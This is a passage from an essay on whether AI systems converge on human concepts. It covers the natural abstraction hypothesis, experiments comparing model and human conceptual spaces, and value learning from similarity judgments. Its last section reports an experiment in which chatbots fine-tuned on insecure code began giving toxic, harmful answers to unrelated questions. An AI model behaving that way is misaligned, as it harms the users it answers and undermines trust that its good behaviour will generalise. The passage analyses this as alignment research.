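Wentworth illustrates the first claim with balls bouncing around a box without losing energy. Anyone who knew every position and speed exactly could in principle predict where each ball would be an hour later. But each collision magnifies the slightest error, and after a while the only information left is the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box, which collisions can't change. This is why a few quantities are enough to describe a gas. A brain, a neural network and an alien would all have reason to track them, because nothing else about the gas helps predict distant events. Similarly, a gear contains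 a huge number of atoms, but only its angle of rotation affects the rest of the gearbox.

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* presents all this as an empirical claim that nobody yet had the tools to test. Wentworth wanted to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the summaries in any environment and display them in a standard form. The hypothesis would pass if the algorithm returned trees and cars when pointed at the real world. He first tried a calculation on randomly connected networks of variables, comparing two distant regions with 110 variables each. About three to ten dimensions captured the information in one region about the other. That agrees with the first claim but can't support the second, since people have no concepts for parts of random networks.

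### The navigators and the trees

In a comment under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Sotala wrote that he had pursued "a very similar idea" earlier, and quoted his 2015 suggestion that data and task might favour one way of organizing the world. He now put more weight on the task, and thought that two people in the same environment would develop very different concepts if they had different jobs, or even different tools.

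Sotala's example was traditional Polynesian navigation. A navigator sailing from one island to another imagines a third island and tracks its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this third island was an emergency refuge, although it may not exist. The navigators had extreme difficulty understanding what a map drawn from above represented. Both groups had human brains and knew the same sea and stars. Sotala also pointed out that "adult" is a very natural concept to a child, because adults can help or hinder a child in ways that other children can't.

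Wentworth accepted that values have some influence on concepts. An alien that observed the Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of a tree, just as people on an equatorial island may have no concept of snow. But he expected the available abstractions to form a discrete set. A mind either uses the concept of a tree or doesn't, and "there is no continuum of tree-like abstractions." On this view, the world determines which concepts are available, and values only affect which of them a mind uses. If so, a designer could specify human concepts precisely without a detailed model of human values.

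This would also help explain how people settle on "powers of two" in the number game. Wentworth noted that one person can learn what another means by a word without an enormous number of examples, which would be impossible if every grouping of atoms were a candidate meaning. If the world contains only a few well-separated candidates, a few examples are enough for a machine as well as a child.

He read the aeroplane case differently from Sotala. He argued that people are bad at putting their concepts into words, so the legal phrase about an indefinite extent was a poor description of ownership, and the aeroplane exposed the error. That is convincing for trees, since people didn't decide that trees had never existed when they saw under a microscope that wood consists of cells. It is harder to say what a better description of ownership would have described. Before anyone could fly, nobody's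 use of the concept depended on who controlled the air a mile up, so the concept may not have settled that question. Sotala's reading, that people made a new decision in light of their values, fits this better.

Another commenter doubted that abstractions are discrete at all. Suppose a 256-by-256-pixel picture of a dog is compressed to a palette of 100 colours with as little error as possible. Measuring the error on a different colour scale or photographing the dog from another angle slightly changes the best palette, and a less thorough algorithm also finds a slightly different one. Perhaps concepts likewise shift a little with every small change in a mind's values, senses or experience.

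Wentworth answered that the important words were "slightly different". He drew points that fell into six clumps. One algorithm might find all six, another might find an upper and a lower group, and a third might divide the points into left, middle and right. The algorithms would disagree a little about where each clump ends, but they wouldn't produce a smooth range of groupings between six and one.

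Both analogies seem right about their own examples. The points come in clumps, but the colours in a photograph may shade into one another, so the right analogy for a concept depends on which of the two it resembles. Small differences at the edge of a concept are usually harmless in conversation, but they could matter much more in the extreme cases that worried orthonormal.

### Whether "betrayal" is like "tree"

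Participants in an earlier debate had already asked how intelligent AI systems could become before the argument stopped applying. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah predicted in the Alignment Newsletter's *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* that AI systems would become easier to understand as they began to use human concepts. He thought they would eventually find better concepts that are alien to us, but that a system ten times as intelligent as people would probably still use concepts we could understand.

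One reader objected that this assumes all minds develop concepts in the same sequence. There may be many equally useful sets of concepts, and an AI could go from below human ability to above it without ever having ours. Another participant replied that the world largely determines which concepts a mind forms, since even aliens who paid attention would notice trees and the patterns of behaviour we call anger and sadness.

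A third accepted this for trees but not for betrayal. What counts as betrayal depends on how human minds work, and so on the concepts people already have, and the same is true of most of the important human values. The reply was that any AI that deals with people will need the concept to predict them. If somebody breaks a promise to a friend, a system that can't recognize betrayal will mispredict what the friend does next.

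That reply is a good reason to expect an AI to learn which acts people call betrayal. But it relies on a narrower form of convergence, because the "world" that fixes this concept consists of human beings, and a mind that never met any would have no use for the concept. The reply also leaves open whether the AI would apply the concept as people would to situations in which nobody has yet felt betrayed.

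Much the same disagreement came up again under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, with "justice" as the difficult case. A commenter thought that game theory might supply some natural abstractions related to justice, but that the human concept also depends on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. The commenter also supported Sotala with a more general argument that a summary depends on what its user wants only when it has to leave out something relevant, because the user must then choose what to lose. Human memory and attention are limited, so many human concepts probably depend on what people want in this way.

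John Maxwell, another commenter, distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. In the "unique" version, there is one natural set of abstractions for people and machines alike. In the "useful" version, there are several good sets, but few enough that an AI that searches widely will probably find ours among them. He believed only the useful version, citing differences in concepts between cultures, such as the lack of a number zero in some ancient ones. Under that version, someone still has to check which of the machine's concepts match human ones.

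*The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a survey of the evidence from December 2021, discussed Sotala's navigators as a difficulty for the unique version of the hypothesis. It suggested that the sea and stars may determine a set of abstractions, and that the navigators' tools and aims affected only which ones they used. The survey also reported that Wentworth gave a probability of about 70 per cent that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values. He corrected this in the comments, saying that the 70 per cent was for the inputs to human values, the things people care about, and that he would now say at least 85 per cent. He was less sure that the values themselves are natural abstractions, mainly because they can differ widely between cultures.

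### What the later theorems assume

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell later made the idea of a summary more exact. *Natural Latents* explains that a natural latent contains "all and only" the information about one part of the world that is relevant to another. If two pictures share only a pattern of green lines, the lines are the natural latent between them. Similarly, the general properties of dogs are what you can learn about one dog from another.

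In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell proved a theorem about when two minds can translate such summaries into each other. They assume that both minds make the same predictions about the same observable things, though each may explain those things with its own hidden variables. Suppose one mind's summary captures everything the two pictures have in common, so that anyone who knows it learns nothing more about the second picture from the first. Suppose the other mind's summary can be read off either picture alone. Then the first summary must contain the second. If it left any part out, someone who knew the first summary could still read that part off the first picture and so learn more about the second picture, which contradicts the assumption. If both summaries meet both conditions, each determines the other. The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

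The theorem doesn't require the two minds to learn in similar ways. But it assumes that their predictions already agree, and it applies only where a natural latent exists. It doesn't show that harm or dignity has a natural latent, or that a mind will use the latents available to it.

It also assumes a division of the world into parts. A related concession, in a comment on *Natural Latents*, is that the data may leave only a small set of candidate clusters, but only once somebody has chosen the axes. Gärdenfors's colour space raised the same issue. One reply to critics of the theory is that physics strongly favours one division, because causes act locally and no creature's senses scramble together five distant patches of space. That seems a reasonable answer for dogs and gases, but nobody has identified the parts for well-being.

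Sotala's 2015 paper and Wentworth's hypothesis therefore differ on what a machine must have in common with people. For Sotala it is the brain's way of forming concepts, and after 2016 probably the brain's rewards too. Wentworth's hypothesis requires only that both learn to predict the same world.

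## 2023 to 2026: what trained networks have shown

Large language models made it possible to test this disagreement. These networks learn mainly by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. They don't copy the brain's way of learning, and they have no bodily needs, such as the need for salt, or childhood social rewards, such as praise for sharing toys. Sotala's 2015 argument gives no particular reason to expect such networks to learn human concepts, but Wentworth's hypothesis does, at least for things like trees.

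### The odd one out

Psychologists can study how someone organizes objects by naming three, such as an almond, a satellite and a carrot, and asking which is the odd one out. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave this task to two AI models, using short descriptions of the objects for GPT-3.5 and photographs for Gemini Pro Vision. The 1,854 everyday objects make about 1.06 billion possible trios, so the researchers sampled 4.7 million and compared the models' answers with the same number from people.

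They then reconstructed a conceptual space from each set of answers. Their method gives every object a weight on a number of dimensions and adjusts the weights until they predict which objects a judge will keep together. It needed about 60 dimensions for people and for both models, and the researchers kept 66. They did not choose the dimensions' meanings in advance, but most were easy to name afterwards, for example as "food-related" or "animal-related".

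Of each model's 66 dimensions, 31 for GPT-3.5 and 42 for Gemini correlated fairly strongly (above 0.4) with a human one. The GPT-3.5 space also sorted 83 per cent of objects correctly into 18 familiar categories, compared with 78 per cent for the Gemini space, 87 per cent for the human one and about 10 per cent by chance.

People had dimensions for red, white and black and for shapes like tubes and spheres, which GPT-3.5 lacked. Gemini had some for shape but none for particular colours. The models made finer distinctions between categories, for example separating livestock from wild animals. People's answers also produced one dimension for animals and another for disgusting things, while Gemini's merged the two into a single dimension for insects. Disgust is about the closest thing to a value in this set of household objects, and it is one of the reactions Sotala expected a machine without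 our evolutionary history to lack. This one merged dimension is slight evidence for his prediction.

Du and colleagues also compared the spaces with brain scans of people looking at natural scenes, a test similar to the one Sotala had proposed. In one analysis, GPT-3.5's space matched the geometry of the brain activity about 60 per cent as well as the space from human answers did, and Gemini's matched it about 85 per cent as well. Both models are now old, but a small comparison with GPT-4, on 2,171 trios, still found notable differences from people.

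### Inside the categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether trained networks agree with people about both category membership and typicality. A network could agree with people about which things are birds but disagree about which birds are typical. They used data that psychologists collected in the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, with ratings of how typical each item is.

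The researchers used a standard algorithm to cluster the vectors that more than 40 language models assign to the items. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the human categories, the models reached about 0.55 at their best layers. Model size made surprisingly little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. The simple word embeddings that had impressed Sotala in 2015 did about as well as modern systems.

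The models did less well on typicality. For each item, Shani and colleagues measured how close its vector was to that of the category name. If a model captures typicality, "robin" should lie closer to "bird" than "penguin" does. The correlation with human ratings was below 0.15 for most of the modern text-generating models, while BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best matched the typicality ratings less well than the input layer did.

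The researchers also scored each set of clusters on compactness, which combines the information needed to pick out an item with the spread of items inside a cluster. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories every time, and the researchers took this as a sign that models compress where people preserve nuance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the clustering algorithm works by making the spread small, and spread is half of the score.

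The typicality result may also depend on how typicality is measured. Du and colleagues compared the distances between a model's vectors with the answers the same model gave. For one model that handles images as well as text, the answers correlated with human similarity judgments at 0.70 and the distances only at 0.42. For a text-only model the two were nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.49. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models had to infer a concept from context. The representations they formed predicted human judgments well and resembled patterns of brain activity. The distance between two word vectors may therefore understate what a model has learned about robins and penguins.

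Even so, trained networks reproduce the broad categories more reliably than the ranking of members within them, from typical to borderline. That ranking matters a great deal for values, because clear cases of harm such as torture are easy to classify and the difficult cases are usually borderline.

### Pictures and words

All these language models learned from text that people wrote, so the objection that Sotala accepted about word embeddings also applies to their agreement with people. A better test compares a network that has seen only text with one that has seen only pictures.

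In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that such networks are converging. As vision models and language models grow, the distances between the same things in their representations become more alike. The hypothesis, named after Plato's ideal forms, is that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. This is close to Wentworth's third claim, but the paper includes measurements.

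The main measurement works with pictures and their captions. For each picture, researchers find the *k* pictures that the vision model places nearest to it. They do the same for its caption in the language model and count how many of the neighbours correspond:

score = (number of shared neighbours) / *k*

The original test used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and *k* = 10. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated it in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) and found a score of 0.135. On average, the two models shared a little more than one neighbour in ten, compared with about one in a hundred by chance.

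But with only 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very near. Two models can both place a car closest to the only other cars in the set and still differ on which cars are most alike. Koepke and colleagues therefore enlarged the set to 15 million pairs, and the score fell to 0.008. With more pictures and captions available, a car's nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same make. Two vision models, or two language models, still shared between 35 and 62 per cent of their neighbours in the larger sets. The agreement between pictures and words also held steady when the researchers counted the nearest one per cent of the set instead of the nearest ten items.

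Koepke and colleagues tested whether the captions had left too much out by giving the language models generated captions of up to 500 words. Agreement improved at first but levelled off somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Vision and language models reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between two vision models on a measure dominated by the broadest differences between things, but only 51 to 58 per cent on one that takes in the whole ordering. The fine detail isn't noise, because six language models agreed with one another almost perfectly about the order within categories. Networks agree on the details when they learn from the same kind of data, but otherwise mostly on the broad differences.

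Chance can also inflate such scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, note that researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 24 layers each give 576 comparisons, so deeper networks are more likely to produce a high match by chance. Wider networks, which use longer vectors, also score higher on some measures even when they have nothing in common. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their pictures, recompute the score many times, and count only what exceeds the shuffled results. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall layout disappeared, but the agreement about neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of about a thousand is still a coarse measure,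 so the remaining agreement is about broad categories.

The latest test gives the original claim more support. Koepke and colleagues had found that recent language models no longer match vision models better as they become more capable. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found the same weak trend with short, noisy captions. But with careful human-written image descriptions, the correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its match with vision models rose to 0.66. It was still 0.59 when they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. The vision and language models shared over 30 per cent of their neighbours, compared with about 50 per cent for two models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues used sets of 1,024 pairs, so their result also concerns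 the outline.

Much of the human likeness probably comes from human text. Very simple word embeddings already recover the human categories, which suggests that almost any learner could find them in text. Du and colleagues also examined SimCLR, a network trained only on pictures, and found hardly any dimensions of meaning in it, such as food or tools. However, the vision models in the Platonic tests learned without captions and still agree with language models about broad kinds of things. This supports convergence, though people took the photographs and chose what to put in them.

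*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that human similarity judgments about images and about language have much the same structure, and that models based on language models account for that structure best. People learn from both images and language, so a learner with only one of these sources may lack whatever makes the two structures similar in people.

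### Concepts from a machine that never studied people

AlphaZero is a cleaner case because it learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or advice. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its internal representations for concepts beyond existing human knowledge. AlphaZero would have few of these if good learners always found the same concepts. The team then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts they had found, and all four became better at solving such positions.

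This fits Rohin Shah's prediction that capable systems would develop concepts people lack but could still understand. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that there is one natural set of abstractions, which people already have, although a defender could say that chess players just hadn't found all of it yet. Chess also makes understanding unusually easy. The machine and the grandmasters had the same rules and the same goal, so a player could test a new idea by playing it, which nobody can do with an unfamiliar concept of fairness.

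The N+1 problem looks a little less difficult after this experiment, since people can apparently learn some of a machine's new dimensions. But the participants were four of the best chess players in the world, and researchers had to extract the concepts for them first.

### Does a closer match help a machine learn values?

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) drew on philosophy, cognitive science and deep learning to extend the group's earlier argument for aligning concepts before values. The earlier work had also suggested that a machine watching someone's behaviour should infer the person's concepts and values together. Wynn and Sucholutsky ran an experiment to test whether models learn values more easily when they have greater representational alignment, measured as the correlation between a model's and people's judgments of how similar things are.

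A small model in their paper shows why it should. Suppose a learner knows the moral scores *y*₁ and *y*₂ of two actions and has to estimate the score of a third. Let *c* be the similarity it sees between the new action and each of the known ones, and *p* the similarity between the two known ones, on a scale where an action's similarity to itself is 1. The estimate is

*ŷ* = *c* (*y*₁ + *y*₂) / (1 + *p*)

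Suppose stealing sweets scores −1 and stealing a wallet −2, with 0 as neutral, and *p* is 0.5. Someone then keeps a borrowed bicycle. A learner who sees a similarity of 0.8 to the thefts will estimate −1.6. Another who had the same lessons but sees a similarity of 0.2 will estimate −0.4 and regard the act as almost harmless. Soares's smiling doll example shows the reverse mistake, because the machine overestimates the similarity between the doll and a happy person.

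Wynn and Sucholutsky wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. They had 200 people rate how similar the actions were and another 200 rate them on ten scales, including morality, honesty and compassion. A simple learning program then used a fixed set of similarity judgments from one of 20 language models. It trained on 25 actions for 1,000 rounds, choosing among the available actions and receiving the human rating as its reward. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

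The table gives the correlation between a model's match with human similarity judgments and the program's results on the unseen actions. A "bad choice" is an action that people rated below 50 out of 100.

| Scale | Correlation with average rating earned | Correlation with number of bad choices |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.55 | −0.66 |
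| Compassion | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | 0.22 |

A closer match helped on every scale except difficulty, which Wynn and Sucholutsky suspect varies too much from person to person. Similarities between practice actions and new ones mattered most, as the formula would suggest. For morality, the match's correlation with the rating earned was 0.77 when they measured the match only on those similarities, and 0.50 when they measured it only on similarities among the practice actions.

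They also tried a deliberately silly representation, in which two actions are similar if their descriptions have about the same number of letters. With it, the program made about 438 immoral choices in 1,000 rounds on the unseen actions, compared with about 18 when it used people's own similarity judgments. But a perfect match of representations doesn't guarantee good results. On compassion, the program made about 410 bad choices even with the human judgments, perhaps because few of the available actions were compassionate.

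The experiment may overstate the advantage of human-like representations. Someone who rates the similarity of robbing a shopkeeper and cheating a taxi driver may well be thinking that both are wrong, in which case the similarity judgments already contain some of the moral ratings that the program is supposed to learn. The raters were also English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the researchers averaged their answers, so the experiment can't show what happens when people's concepts differ as they do between Helsinki and Orissa.

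Wynn and Sucholutsky's results with chatbots complicate the case for concept alignment. They gave nine chatbots a version of the task, and most averaged less than one immoral choice. How well a chatbot matched human similarity judgments had a correlation of only 0.1 with the rating it earned. None of the matches were close. GPT-4 had the best of all the models they measured, at 0.40. The researchers attribute the chatbots' performance to extensive training to follow human preferences. Such training can apparently make up for a loose match, at least on easy cases.

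### Having the concept and acting on it

Training can also have the opposite effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who took chatbots that had already learned to behave well and trained them further on a narrow task, using examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. Afterwards the models wrote insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in one of the Qwen models, a Chinese family with downloadable weights.

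Control models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational, didn't change in this way. Security holes alone therefore can't explain the effect. It seems to depend on whether the assistant in the examples is doing something wrong. A model that responds to that difference must represent something like wrongdoing, in a form general enough to connect a hidden flaw in a program with a cruel answer to a stranger.

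So the experiment is probably bad news about motives but moderately good news about concepts. Training on bad code more likely changed how the models used their concept of harm than erased it. Soares's old objection, that a machine can have the concept of harm and do harm anyway, then applies to an actual system. The experiment even suggests that a human-like concept can make matters worse. A person who saw a colleague secretly sabotage code would expect other bad behaviour from him, and the models seem to have generalized in a similar way. A learner with a cruder idea of wrongdoing might have learned only to write bad code.

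The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that an AI may not need human-like motives to generalize safely. An assistant might refuse to help with a burglary for reasons that no person would recognize, but those reasons wouldn't hurt anyone if it also refused in situations unlike any in its training. On this view, developers have to make sure that the machine doesn't do seriously harmful things when circumstances change. This is a narrower goal than reproducing the whole of human value, and it doesn't require giving the machine compassion or the Westermarck effect.

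The argument is persuasive about motives, and the chatbots' good results despite a loose match fit it fairly well. But those results came from familiar cases like theft and unpaid taxis. In Betley's experiment, well-behaved models also changed for the worse after training that looked limited to code, so good behaviour beforehand is weak evidence of how an AI will generalize from the next thing it learns. And an assistant with strange motives still has to recognize a burglary. If its concept of harm matches ours in outline but differs in detail, as the picture and language models differ from each other, it could sincerely avoid everything it counts as harm and still build the smiling dolls.
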